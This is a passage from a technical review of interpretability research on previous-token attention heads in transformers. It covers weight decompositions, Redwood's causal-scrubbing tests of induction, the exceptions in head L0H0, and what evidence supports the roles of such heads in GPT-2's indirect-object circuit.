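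The sine part is not necessary for every rotary previous-token head, either. Li trained small two-layer models with a penalty that suppressed it, and the models still learned induction, though they took about 1.4 times as long. Their previous-token heads again peaked at offset 1, using cosines alone. This is possible if some of the cosines have negative coefficients and so lower the current token's score.

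### Taking a head's weights apart

The mean-and-deviation split assigns everything that varies to the deviations, but it does not show what they respond to. Bushnaq and colleagues used a method that can. They wrote each weight matrix of their 67-million-parameter model (four layers of six heads) as a sum of simple parts, which they call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^T.$$

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the input with one direction, $V_c$, multiplies a fixed vector, $U_c$, by the result, and adds this to the output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so many different sets of subcomponents would sum to the same weights. The training method favours sets in which the model needs few subcomponents on any one token.

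The method uses a second network to predict the causal importance of every subcomponent on every token, from 0 to 1. If a subcomponent's importance is 0, removing all or part of it, along with any other unimportant subcomponents, should not change the model's output. The method tests this with random removals and with removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. It also penalises high importance values, so a subcomponent should count as important only where the model needs it. The finished decomposition has about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them per token.

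The decomposition is an approximation. The original model has a loss of 2.71. Removing random amounts of the unimportant subcomponents raises the loss to 2.84, and removing all of them raises it to 2.94. A longer search for damaging removals can still find some that break the model completely. The subcomponents can therefore be useful guides to what the weights do, but small effects need separate confirmation.

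In the attention layers, the method splits the query and key matrices, so every attention score becomes a sum over pairs of a query part and a key part. For head $h$, the score is

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_c \cdot x_i)\,\Big[(U_c^h)^T R(j-i)\, U_{c'}^h\Big]\,(V_{c'} \cdot x_j).$$

Here $c$ runs over the query parts and $c'$ over the key parts. The expression in square brackets is the pair's interaction strength, which depends only on the head and the offset. The factors on either side measure how strongly the two tokens activate the two parts. Layer 1, counting from zero, uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts, so each head has 720 possible pairs.

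If each part of a pair has the same activation on every token, the pair would contribute a score that depends only on offset, as in the hand-built head. A pair whose key part responds only to commas would contribute a conditional score, which is present only for commas and changes with their distance.

### The pair behind recent-token attention

Query part 316 and key part 329 have the largest weights in layer 1 and are also causally important most often, on 96.7 per cent and 99.8 per cent of tokens respectively. Their interaction is strong and positive at small offsets and weak or negative at larger ones, so it favours recent tokens in general, and the previous token most clearly.

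Both parts have their largest weights in L1H1, the model's clearest previous-token head. They also have substantial weights in other heads, where their interaction follows a similar curve. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed query part 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been high. Removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect.

This experiment shows that recent-token attention depends on the query part, but it does not isolate the pair. Removing the query part also removes its interactions with other key parts, including one that responds to punctuation. In a more specific test on individual prompts, the researchers subtracted only the contribution of the pair 316–329 from the scores, and strong attention to recent tokens again disappeared across the heads. Together, the two tests are convincing evidence that this pair produces most of the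 layer's recent-token attention.

High causal-importance frequencies do not show that the pair is purely positional. Causal importance measures whether the model's output depends on a part at a given token, not how strongly the token activates that part. Key part 329 could be important on nearly every token and still be twice as active on nouns as on verbs, in which case the pair's contribution at the same offset would be twice as large for nouns. Whether the pair is purely positional depends on how much the activations $V_c \cdot x_i$ and $V_{c'} \cdot x_j$ vary across tokens, which a frequency of 99.8 per cent does not measure.

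Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the computation is distributed across heads. The parts do span several heads, but the method could return such parts even if each head worked without the others. Suppose six independent heads each built a constant query from the same constant direction in the residual stream, as in Wendler's construction. Their stacked query weights would have the form $U V^T$, with one shared direction to read and a different vector to write for each head, so the method could return a single part for all six.

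The OV circuits provide some evidence that different heads copy different information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads read from the residual stream when copying. These generally overlapped about as little as those of random matrices, or slightly less, and the heads also wrote to largely separate directions. Each head plausibly copies a different part of the information about the previous token, since a head has only 128 dimensions and the residual stream has 768. However, the differences from chance were small, and the researchers call the evidence weak.

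### Parts that respond to particular tokens

L1H1 gives the previous token only about 60 per cent of its attention. Key part 119 may help explain where the other 40 per cent goes. It responds to punctuation, brackets, spaces and line breaks, and to some common words such as "the" and "and". It is important on 16 per cent of tokens. Its partner is again query part 316, which is almost always active, so the pair's effect depends on whether the key token is of the right kind and at the right distance.

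The effect differs from head to head:

- In L1H1, it seems to make punctuation and similar tokens attend more to themselves.
- In L1H0 and L1H5, it draws attention to such tokens a few places back.
- In L1H4, the head least involved in previous-token attention, it draws attention to them from much further away.
- L1H2 responds only mildly, to very recent ones, and L1H3 seems to respond to a smaller selection of them.

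For example, suppose the always-active pair in L1H1 gives a score of 1 to the current token, 3 to the previous token and 2 to the token before that. The previous token then gets 67 per cent of the attention. If the current token is a comma and key part 119 adds 2 points to its score, the comma and the previous token each get 42 per cent, even though the always-active pair contributes the same amounts to the scores as before.

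The result for L1H1 is less certain than the others. The interaction between query part 316 and key part 119 is strongest at larger offsets in several heads, including L1H1, which would suggest attention to earlier punctuation rather than to the current token. The observation about self-attention comes from attention patterns on sample prompts, and Bushnaq and colleagues word it cautiously. They did not measure how much L1H1's attention to the previous token would rise without the punctuation part.

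Self-attention on these tokens cannot explain most of the missing 40 per cent. If L1H1 attended only to the current token whenever key part 119 was important on it, and only to the previous token otherwise, its mean attention to the previous token would still be 84 per cent, so at least 24 of the 40 points must come from elsewhere. Attention to earlier punctuation could supply some of them. A blunt positional peak could also contribute, since the hand-built head with $\alpha = 1$ has no content component and also gives the previous token about 60 per cent of its attention.

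Wendler suggests finding purely positional heads by searching for query and key matrices of rank one, which consist of a single part of the form $U V^T$. L1H1 would fail this test because of key part 119, but its always-active pair would pass. A head can thus contain a nearly constant positional part and still have an attention pattern that changes with the tokens.

Content can also produce attention to the previous token. Query part 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts with two key parts, one for "it" and another mainly for "there". When "is" follows "it", L1H3 attends from the verb to the word before it, and L1H5 does so more weakly. This would raise both heads' average scores at offset 1. But the parts match these verbs to particular words, which are usually one place back, and they sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

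A few other parts depend mostly on a token's position in the text. Two query parts tend to be active on the tokens just after the first one, and three key parts are usually important only on the first few tokens. Rotations encode only offsets, so the information about absolute position must come from elsewhere, such as the causal mask.

### How far one small model can be a guide

The decomposition shows that a trained rotary model can combine an almost always-active preference for recent tokens with conditional preferences in the same head. Because it covers only one model, it cannot show how common this arrangement is or whether key part 119 has counterparts in other models. Bushnaq and colleagues also analysed attention in detail in only one layer, starting with the parts that had the largest weights, and a different decomposition might divide the weights differently.

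The always-active pair is the result most likely to generalise. Cheng and colleagues found nearly constant directions for queries and keys in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the first-layer head in Gemma 7B uses the high frequencies that a constant pair would need. These findings come from different methods and from models more than a hundred times larger.

The conditional parts may matter less in large models, or at least in their sharpest heads. L1H1's peak is blunt enough that a few extra points can redirect much of its attention. Gemma's head 8, by contrast, favoured the previous token over the current one by at least 10.6 points on all seven tokens measured. A punctuation part would have to offset that whole difference for a comma in head 8 to attend equally to itself and the word before it.

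## Tokens that make the head look elsewhere, and what ignoring them costs an induction circuit

Redwood Research studied a previous-token head in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The head often attends elsewhere on apostrophes, full stops and a few common words. The researchers measured how well the simple account of induction explains the model, and how much the account improves when it allows for these exceptions. The simple account explains the model poorly, mostly for reasons other than the head's exceptions.

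### Swapping in another text

The researchers used causal scrubbing, which Redwood's write-up describes as an algorithm for testing formal hypotheses about how a network produces a behaviour.

1. State which inputs matter to each component and which do not.
2. Pair each text with another text chosen at random.
3. Run the model on the original text, but compute everything that supposedly doesn't matter from the other text.
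4. Measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

If the hypothesis is right, the predictions should stay about as good as before. Unlike setting a component's output to zero, resampling from a real text gives later layers the kind of values they normally get, so any damage is more likely to come from lost information than from strange inputs.

The researchers identified L1H5 and L1H6 as induction heads and L0H0 as the previous-token head by looking at attention patterns on short texts. The model adds position vectors to queries and keys but not to values, as in *Shortformer*, so what L0H0 copies depends only on the identity of the tokens it attends to.

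The test used web text in sequences of 300 tokens and included only predictions where the current token was on a chosen list. The list came from comparing two simple predictors. The first used only how often each token follows the current one in general. The second also raised the probability of a token that had followed the current one earlier in the same text. The list contains the tokens after which the second predictor did better on average. The hypotheses recover less of the loss when the test includes all tokens.

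On the selected tokens, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on the paired text. The gap of 0.053 is what the induction heads contribute, and a hypothesis that leads to a loss of $L$ recovers this share of it:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

For example, a loss of 0.1865 would be a recovery of 50 per cent. Recovery is negative if replacing a component's input makes predictions worse than the baseline, and above 100 per cent if it makes them better than the original model's.

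### The simple story as a testable claim

Take the earlier example of a text that contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. The simple account of induction makes three claims about the induction head at the second "Ada":

- Its query comes only from the embedding of "Ada".
- Its key at the first "Lovelace" comes only from L0H0's record that "Ada" came before.
- Its value there comes only from the embedding of "Lovelace".

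The claim about keys contains the idealised previous-token head. To test it, the researchers took L0H0's whole attention pattern from the paired text and let the original text in at only one place, the previous token. With primes for the paired text, the head's output at position $i$ becomes

$$o_i = A'_{i,i-1}\, W_O W_V\, x_{i-1} + \sum_{j \neq i-1} A'_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x'_j.$$

If L0H0 gives 90 per cent of its attention to the previous token at this position in the paired text, the record of "Ada" gets a weight of 0.9, and the other 10 per cent of the output comes from unrelated tokens. The head can therefore pass this test without putting all its attention on the previous token, as long as its pattern is interchangeable between texts and no other position contributes anything that matters.

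This claim alone recovered 79 per cent of the loss, the claim about values 90 per cent, and the claim about queries only 51 per cent. All three together recovered 35 per cent. Redwood had described the experiment to some of the researchers who wrote *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and asked them to guess the results. Their guesses were roughly right, so at least some specialists did not take the simple account literally.

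The 79 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of the idealised head either, because the experiment also removed everything else that normally goes into the key, including the token's own embedding and the outputs of the other seven heads in the first layer. If any of these mattered, even a perfect previous-token head would have fallen short.

### Where the missing loss was

Redwood then loosened the hypothesis step by step. The last column multiplies the separate results for queries, keys and values.

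| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| 1. All first-layer heads, borrowed patterns | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| 2. The last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| 3. Real patterns for four heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 4. Copies treated as the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
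| 5. Typical and atypical positions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

Refinement 1 lets every first-layer head contribute through its usual attention to the current or previous token. Many heads attend partly to the current token and transform its information predictably, and the induction heads could easily learn to use the transformed version. The attention patterns still come from the paired text.

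Refinement 2 lets the queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it, which allows longer matches. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so when the name recurs, both "urs" and the "D" before it match the earlier occurrence. Comparing both tokens gives an induction head stronger evidence of a match. These three positions were the smallest set tried that captured nearly all of the effect.

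Refinement 3 deals with L0H1, L0H2 and L0H5, which often attend to copies of the current token. For example, L0H2 attends from one occurrence of "Democratic" to all the earlier ones. An attention pattern taken from another text directs these heads to the wrong positions, because the copies in that text are at different positions. Refinement 3 therefore keeps the real attention patterns of these three heads and L0H0 when forming queries and keys. This version recovered the most, 91 per cent, but it is also the least specific, because it doesn't specify what those patterns depend on.

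Refinement 4 removes part of that freedom by treating the three heads as if they always attended to the current token when forming queries. First-layer values hold only token identity, so copying from an earlier "Democratic" gives the same result as copying from the current one. For the keys, the hypothesis returns to refinement 2 and again borrows L0H0's pattern. Together, all three claims recovered 86 per cent.

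In every row, the product is within two points of the joint result, as expected if induction needs a good query, a good key and a good value, and the three kinds of damage are roughly independent. We can therefore use the product to estimate how much of the shortfall comes from each claim. If only the simple story's claim about keys had been perfect, the joint result would have been about 46 per cent ($0.51 \times 0.90$) instead of 35. Perfecting the claim about queries alone would have raised it to about 71 per cent.

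Even within the keys, most of the shortfall has little to do with where L0H0 attends. Adding information that the simple account left out, such as other heads' outputs and the token two places back, improved the keys from 79 to 91 per cent while L0H0 was still using a borrowed pattern. Restoring the real patterns of L0H0 and the three copy-seeking heads added another 6 points.

L0H0's departures from a fixed pattern therefore account for at most about 6 of the 21 points missing from the keys, and about 5 of the 65 points missing overall. Those 5 points amount to less than 0.003 of loss. The split depends on the order of the refinements, because L0H0's pattern might have mattered more when the induction heads had fewer other sources of information.

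### Where L0H0 looks instead

The researchers found these departures by reading attention patterns on ordinary web text.

| Where it happens | What L0H0 does |
|---|---|
| After part of a multi-token apostrophe, as at "ve" in "I've" | Skips the apostrophe and attends to "I" |
| After part of a multi-token quotation mark | Departs from its usual pattern |
| After "a" or "an" | Departs from its usual pattern, attending two places back after "a" |
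| On a full stop | Often attends more than usual to the full stop itself |
| On "to" | Sometimes attends to "to" itself |
| On "Barcelona", in one example | Attends substantially to the start token |

The tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe in this example into two tokens, so L0H0 attends three places back from "ve" to reach "I". "Been" also attends partly to "I", although the token just before it is "ve".

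L0H0 is in the first layer, so its scores depend only on the two tokens and their positions, not on whether "ve" belongs to a contraction or a full stop ends a sentence. "Ve" must attend to "I" because "I" scores higher with "ve" than the pieces of the apostrophe do, by enough to outweigh the positional preference for the previous token. As in GPT-2's first layer, this could come from a term that lowers an apostrophe's score for every query or from one specific to the pair of tokens. The attention patterns are not enough to determine which, but the QK weights could be.

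To test whether the exceptions matter, Redwood divided positions into two classes. A position is atypical if the previous token is "a", "an" or part of a multi-token quotation character, or if the current token is a full stop or "to". All other positions are typical. Redwood then replaced L0H0's attention at each position with its attention at the same position in a text where that position belongs to the same class.

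This rule, refinement 5 in the table, raised the result for keys from 91 to 94 per cent and the joint result from 86 to 89. The three-point gain for keys is half the difference between borrowed patterns and real ones, which is good for such a crude rule. A word after "a" can still borrow its pattern from a full stop, even though L0H0 looks further back in one case and at the current token in the other. The rule also treats "been" in "I've been" as typical.

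Some of the 3-point improvement, perhaps most, may come from protecting ordinary positions rather than from preserving the exceptions, so it does not show that the exceptions help the model. Suppose that one position in ten is atypical and that the paired texts are independent. With unrestricted borrowing, 9 per cent of positions are atypical ones that receive a typical pattern, and another 9 per cent are ordinary ones that receive an atypical pattern. In the second group, L0H0 fails to record the previous token where it normally would. With an idealised head that has a constant weight of 1 on the previous token, this failure would not occur.

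For the same reason, the experiments probably overstate how much is lost by treating L0H0 as an ideal previous-token head. The idealised head would lose any benefit L0H0 gets from attending to other tokens, but it would not add exceptions taken from other texts.

### Similar exceptions in other models

Evidence from other models is much less specific. The closest parallel is the punctuation-sensitive key part in Bushnaq and colleagues' rotary model, which responds to many of the same kinds of token. But the same token can have opposite effects in different heads. Gemma 7B's apostrophe head attends to the previous token only when that token is an apostrophe, which is nearly the reverse of what L0H0 does.

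Definitions of previous-token heads often leave room for exceptions. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) studied Llama 2-7B, which uses rotary position embeddings, on 1,000 sentences of web text. They counted a head as a previous-token head if the previous token supplied more than half of its influence in at least 70 per cent of cases, so a head could pass and still draw mostly on other tokens in three cases out of ten. Influence here measures how much each token's contribution accounts for the vector it is added to, so a token can receive a lot of attention but have little influence. Several heads passed, and almost all of them were by far the most important heads in their layers.

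The same study found that in Llama 2-7B, the first full stop in a text acts like a second start token for most of the network. Later tokens attend to it as they would to the start token, even when it doesn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas". This matters for exceptions like "Barcelona", where attention goes to the start token, because a head that defaults to the start token could seem to respond to punctuation when it is using the same default.

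A more systematic way to find exceptions is to subtract a head's average attention at each offset and see what is left. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) did this for models trained on artificial grammars:

$$B_{ij}(x) = A_{ij}(x) - \bar{A}_{i-j},$$

where $\bar{A}_{i-j}$ is the head's average attention at that offset. The remaining attention was strongly biased towards the last token of grammatical units, and it dropped off quickly at the tokens on either side. For a previous-token head, a large negative value at offset 1 would mark an exception, and a positive value elsewhere would show where the attention went. The result covers attention heads in general, though, and artificial grammars have no apostrophes or articles.

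Common function words do not always disturb a positional head. *exBERT* (2019), which presents a tool for exploring the model BERT, examined a head that attends to the next word. A search for cases similar to one occurrence of "of" returned 50 matches, and the head attended to the following word in all of them. Because the search selected similar cases, this result is weak evidence about unusual contexts.

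### Word starts and pieces of the same word

L0H0's skip from "ve" to "I" also lands on the start of a written word, so some previous-token heads may follow word boundaries. There is little evidence for this. Several studies show that attention in early layers differs inside words, but none of them shows a language model's previous-token head systematically jumping to the start of a word.

The most direct evidence on word starts comes from a different kind of model. *Does Chinese BERT Encode Word Structure?* (Wang, Cui and Zhang, 2020) studied a BERT model that reads Chinese one character at a time and can attend to later characters as well as earlier ones. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so the input does not mark where they begin and end. One head in the third layer gave an average of 59.7 per cent of its attention from the last character of a word to the first character of the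 same word, compared with about 4 per cent if attention were spread evenly.

In a two-character word, however, the first character is also the previous one, so a head that favours the previous character will also attend from the last character to the first. One head in the third layer gave 61.5 per cent of its attention to the previous character in general. The ninth layer provides better evidence, because no head there gave the previous character more than 12.1 per cent on average, yet one gave 55.3 per cent from the last character of a word to the first. A fixed preference for the previous character cannot produce that difference.

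It is still unclear how often these heads attend more than one position back. The most consistent previous-character head, in the seventh layer, gave that character 91.9 per cent of its attention. In a two-character word, the character before the last is also the first, so this head should score nearly as high on attention from the last character to the first. But no head in its layer scored above 38.2 per cent on that measure. The averages must therefore include many words of other lengths, and Wang and colleagues do not report results separately by length.

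The paper also gives an example of a head that seems to follow whole words. In one sentence, the last character of the word for "problem" attends mostly to the characters of the previous word, "Taiwan", rather than to the character immediately before it. In a table of offsets, a head like this would look like an imprecise previous-token head, even if it picked out the previous word quite accurately. But this is a single example from the model's sixth layer.

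Ferrando and Voita classify some heads in Llama 2-7B as subword-merging heads, in which later pieces of a word take information from earlier pieces of the same word. These heads are in the lower layers and matter mainly for those later pieces. The definition excludes any head that already counts as a previous-token head, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also lists the two types separately. A previous-token head that becomes more reliable inside words would keep its previous-token label, so these labels can't be used to identify such heads.

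There is some evidence that attention to the previous token is stronger inside words in early layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) took 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia articles and measured attention from the second token to the first in Llama 2-7B. For comparison, it measured attention from single-token words to the token before them. In the first two or three layers, attention to the previous token was high in both cases but significantly higher inside two-token words. In later layers, it was higher for single-token words.

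These are averages over all heads in a layer, so the difference could come entirely from subword-merging heads. The preceding token also differs between the two cases, because the second piece of a split word always follows another piece of a word, whereas a single-token word often follows "a", "the" or a comma. If early heads tend to skip such tokens, as L0H0 does after "a", the same difference would appear even if they ignored word boundaries.

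An intervention suggests that where heads attend is not what makes words special in this model. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that are normally a single token in Llama 2-7B and split them in two, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". For some splits, the final layers represented the second piece much as they would the whole word, but for others, such as "err" and "or", they did not. The researchers then paired successful and failed words that shared a second piece, and copied the attention output of layer 1 (counted from zero) from the successful word to the failed one.

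This closed 53 per cent of the gap between the two, measured by similarity to the successful word's normal representation. Three heads together accounted for 39 percentage points. Nearly all of the effect came through the values at the first piece, and copying the queries, keys or attention patterns made almost no difference. So the important heads seem to attend to the first piece in much the same way whatever it is, but copy different information from it.

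A comparison with ordinary phrases suggests the same thing. Doing the same with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6.2 per cent of the gap, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words, on a measure that suited both cases. Copying the same amount from the previous token could easily have a smaller effect in these phrases, because "the" and "a" carry little information that would change the representation of "cat". The difference therefore doesn't establish that the heads attend more closely inside words.

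The experiment is a weak test of whether attention follows word boundaries. Each input contained only the start token and two pieces, so the second piece had few places to attend to. And the first piece was both the previous token and the start of the word.

Longer words help distinguish a head that attends to the previous token from one that always attends to the start of the word. In words of three to six pieces, Busigin and Pinter found that the middle pieces help to pass information from the first piece to the last. Each middle piece does this over two or three layers, and the timing shifts by about one layer for each place along the word. A chain of previous-token steps would produce this pattern, while a head that always attended to the start of the word would not need the middle pieces as relays. But replacing the information in all the middle pieces with information from a failed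 word reduced similarity to the whole word by at most 21 per cent in five-piece words. The last piece may therefore also read the first piece directly, or may already have received its information in an earlier layer.

Keeping attention within a word could help with a different kind of copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes copying text token by token from copying it using word-level information gathered over several tokens. A strict previous-token head supports token-by-token copying, while heads that gather the pieces of a word would plausibly support word-level copying. If a larger model has both routes, its performance on meaningful text may suffer less than a two-layer model's when the previous-token head occasionally fails to record the previous token.

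### Useful selection or interference

L0H0's exceptions may be useful. The head may have learned to attend to the most recent informative token, which is usually the previous one, and this would make "previous-token head" an imprecise name. The exceptions may instead be interference. The head may perform several functions with one set of weights, so the scores that suit one function sometimes pull attention away from the previous token when another function requires it.

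The selection reading works well for "a". If L0H0 recorded every "a", each word after one would carry the same record. A later "a" would match them all, and the induction head would spread its attention over many unrelated words. By looking two places back instead, L0H0 avoids these false matches and often records a more distinctive word.

"I've" can also fit this reading. Pieces of the same apostrophe come before "m", "s" and "re" in other contractions, so a record of "I" narrows the choice more than a record of the apostrophe would. Refinement 2 suggests that the induction heads' queries draw on the last three tokens. At the second piece of a later apostrophe, those tokens include "I", so the query could match the record at "ve" when the circuit has to predict the token after the apostrophe. A query based only on the current token would match too early, at "I", when the next token is the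 first piece of the apostrophe.

"To" and the full stop are harder to explain this way. The word before "to" is often informative ("want", "going", "able"), and attending to "to" itself loses some of that information. One possible benefit is that general word frequencies already predict "to" well after such words, so the model may not need induction there.

Interference is plausible because L0H0's output reaches all eight heads in the second layer, only two of which are induction heads, and also contributes directly to the model's predictions. At "ve", for example, information that "I" came earlier in the contraction could help the model predict "been" without any induction. The skip would then be useful for that prediction regardless of its effect on the induction circuit. The weights could also produce some exceptions by accident, with no benefit.

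Some exceptions in previous-token heads look like side effects rather than selection. In GPT-2 small, such heads skip both copies when a word occurs twice in a row, which seems to result from how they lower the current token's score. A similar side effect could explain some of L0H0's exceptions.

An experiment that changes only the exceptional positions could distinguish the two readings. Researchers could force L0H0 to attend exactly one place back at those positions, keep the original text everywhere else, and send the altered output only to the induction heads' keys. The loss should rise if the exceptions help induction, and stay the same or fall if they are interference. Sending the altered output only to the model's direct predictions, or only to the other second-layer heads, would then show whether the exceptions have another function. Redwood's typical–atypical test cannot separate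 these cases because it uses patterns from other texts.

Changing the tokens would help show what triggers an exception. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) did this with heads that seemed to resolve ambiguous words in Pythia models. In "marinated lamb", the word that settles the meaning of "lamb" is also the previous word. One head in the 14-million-parameter model gave such words an average of 0.76 of its attention. Rivière and Trott inserted "kind of" between the two words, as in "tense kind of atmosphere", to see whether heads would still attend to the informative word when it was not adjacent. They also compared attention to the informative words with attention to previous tokens in general.

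The candidate heads in the small model seemed to select informative words, but they were not very robust to changes like these, and some were highly sensitive to the informative word's position. Several heads in the 410-million-parameter model generalised much better. A similar test on L0H0 could replace the apostrophe in "I've" with other tokens, some informative and some not. If L0H0 selects informative tokens, it should skip the uninformative replacements and attend to the informative ones.

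Another check would be to compare models trained from different random seeds. Useful exceptions should reappear across seeds, while accidental ones should vary. The smaller Pythia models, including the two that Rivière and Trott studied, are well suited to this because each has versions trained from several seeds.

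## What a circuit claim can rest on when its heads are imperfect

Exceptions like L0H0's undermine a circuit explanation only if the explanation rules them out, and a label on a diagram often doesn't show whether it does. Researchers who call part of a circuit a previous-token head may be making any of three claims: that later parts of the circuit use what the head writes (the dependence claim), that the head always attends one place back (the destination claim), or that it finds that place by position (the mechanism claim). The last two are the fixed-pattern and position-only claims, applied to offset 1.

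### The evidence each claim needs

Later components might not use the output of a head that attends to the previous token in every text, and a head that often attends elsewhere might still supply what a later head needs. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* found a correlation of 0.63, across the heads of Llama-2-7B, between a head's causal effect on copying a random token and the attention it paid to that token. Attention therefore accounts for only about 40 per cent of the variation in causal effect.

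Testing the dependence claim therefore requires interventions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) checks whether a circuit can still perform its task when the connections outside it carry values from other inputs, and whether the rest of the model fails without the circuit. It also compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, since any large enough part of a model might do fairly well.

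For the destination claim, the difficulty is the word "always". He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a network's internals. To assert a claim with a probability of error of at most $\alpha$, a researcher needs on average at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. Here $D^*$ is the information that each trial gives for telling the true mechanism apart from the most similar one that would make the claim false.

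Suppose a head always attends one place back, and a researcher tests it on randomly chosen tokens. To show at $\alpha = 0.05$ that it misses less than 1 per cent of the time, the researcher needs about 300 tokens, because $D^*$ is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01. Showing that it misses less than once in 100,000 tokens takes about 300,000. No number of random tokens can show that it never misses, because $D^*$ is then zero: the true head is arbitrarily close to heads that miss extremely rarely. A strict destination claim therefore requires a deliberate search for exceptions or an argument from the weights.

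The mechanism claim can fail in the same way even with unlimited data. On texts without repeated tokens, a positional head and a head that matches the previous token's identity can have the same attention pattern, so $D^*$ is zero no matter how many such texts are collected. A different kind of observation can quickly distinguish two mechanisms. He and colleagues built two small networks with identical outputs at a chosen delay but different internal wiring. Measuring inputs and outputs at that delay could never distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

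### Two heads in the indirect-object circuit

The circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* traced in GPT-2 small is a good test case, because later researchers have re-examined it several times. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The circuit as tested has 26 heads. Two of them, L2H2 and L4H11, are previous-token heads, and they have a role in the first of four steps:

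1. At "went", the previous-token heads record that "John" came before.
2. At the second "John", induction heads find this record. They write a signal that the name has occurred before and where. Duplicate-token heads, which attend directly from the second "John" to the first, write a similar signal.
3. At the final "to", another group of heads collects the signal and steers the last group away from "John".
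4. The last group, the name-mover heads, attends to "Mary" and copies it into the prediction.

The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before the scores become probabilities. It averages 3.56 in the full model.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This method runs the model on the original sentence but replaces one head's output with its output on a version with three unrelated names. The replacement reaches only a chosen later component, and only by routes that pass through no other attention head. When that component was the induction heads' keys at the token after the first "John", replacing the output of L4H11 or L2H2 caused the main drops in the logit difference.

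The same test on the induction heads' queries found no significant effect. This is evidence that the alternative induction mechanism in GPT-2, in which the query carries a copied position vector, matters little in these sentences.

The researchers also removed the heads from the circuit by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names.

| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
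|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| L2H2 | 2.28 |
| L4H11 | 1.75 |
| Both | 1.31 |

Removing L4H11 causes a drop of 1.35 points when L2H2 is present but only 0.97 when it is absent, so the two heads' effects overlap. They may write similar records, or part of L2H2's effect may pass through L4H11, as it would if L4H11 aggregates the outputs of earlier heads. With both heads removed, the circuit still favours the right name, probably because the duplicate-token heads provide another route.

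These results are strong evidence for the dependence claim, including for L2H2, which gives less than half of its attention to the previous token when run on Yamagiwa and colleagues' random tokens.

The circuit is less reliable as an account of everything GPT-2 uses. The researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09 points. All four sets they list include L2H2, L4H11 or both. Each set also contains other kinds of head, so the gaps can't be attributed to previous-token heads alone. But GPT-2 has other heads that favour the previous token, and some of them may compensate when L2H2 or L4H11 is removed. This would fit the experiment with quoted strings, where redirecting L4H11 had little effect until its output was doubled.

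### What the tests held fixed

The direct evidence for the destination claim is that L4H11 and L2H2 had the two highest mean scores for attention to the previous token on repeated sequences of random tokens. The researchers call this a strong validation of the heads' role outside the task, but it has the same limits as any average over random tokens.

The task covers very few contexts. The circuit uses these heads at one position, just after the subject's first mention. In the 15 sentence templates, the word at that position is always "and", "went", "had", "were", "got" or "found", and the word before it is one of 100 first names. A head could work perfectly in all these sentences and still fail at every apostrophe, full stop or doubled word.

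The interventions provide almost no evidence about mechanism because they don't change word positions. Path patching swaps names but keeps every word in its place. The averages used for removal come from sentences with the same template, and every inserted name, place and object is one token long, so each average preserves whatever positional information the heads normally pass on.

Testing a connection by replacing its values with those from another text can miss position entirely. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which the only useful information on one connection is position. Replacing that connection's values changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both texts. Setting the values to zero removes the position information and breaks the program. Both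 are standard tests of whether a connection is necessary, and here they give opposite results.

The published tests of the circuit would probably give much the same results whether either head, L4H11 or L2H2, depends entirely on position vectors or partly on matching tokens. Other work, such as the experiments that blurred GPT-2's position vectors, provides better evidence on mechanism.

### When both names occur twice

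*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the circuit on sentences where its algorithm should fail. One version puts "Mary was happy" between the opening clause about the store and "John gave a drink to". Both names then occur twice, so detecting a repeated name does not determine the answer.

The full model still favoured the right name, with a logit difference of 2.12, but the circuit favoured it more strongly, at 2.72. When "Mary" occurred three times, the difference was 1.23 for the model and 3.17 for the circuit. The circuit scores higher because researchers isolate it by keeping the route from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads and replacing the corresponding routes from other words with averages. The circuit therefore receives a clear signal that "John" is a repeat and almost none that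 "Mary" is. When Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections for the second "Mary", the circuit's logit difference fell to 1.62, about 77 per cent of the model's.

They also searched for a new circuit from scratch, and the one they found reused all 26 heads. This result extends the dependence claim for L2H2 and L4H11 to another kind of sentence.

The two heads differed on the destination claim. L4H11 attended about equally to each name from the word after it, regardless of the names' order, whereas L2H2 attended much more strongly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues describe L2H2's behavior as a "first come, first serve" mechanism and suggest that the head helps determine which of the repeated names the model suppresses.

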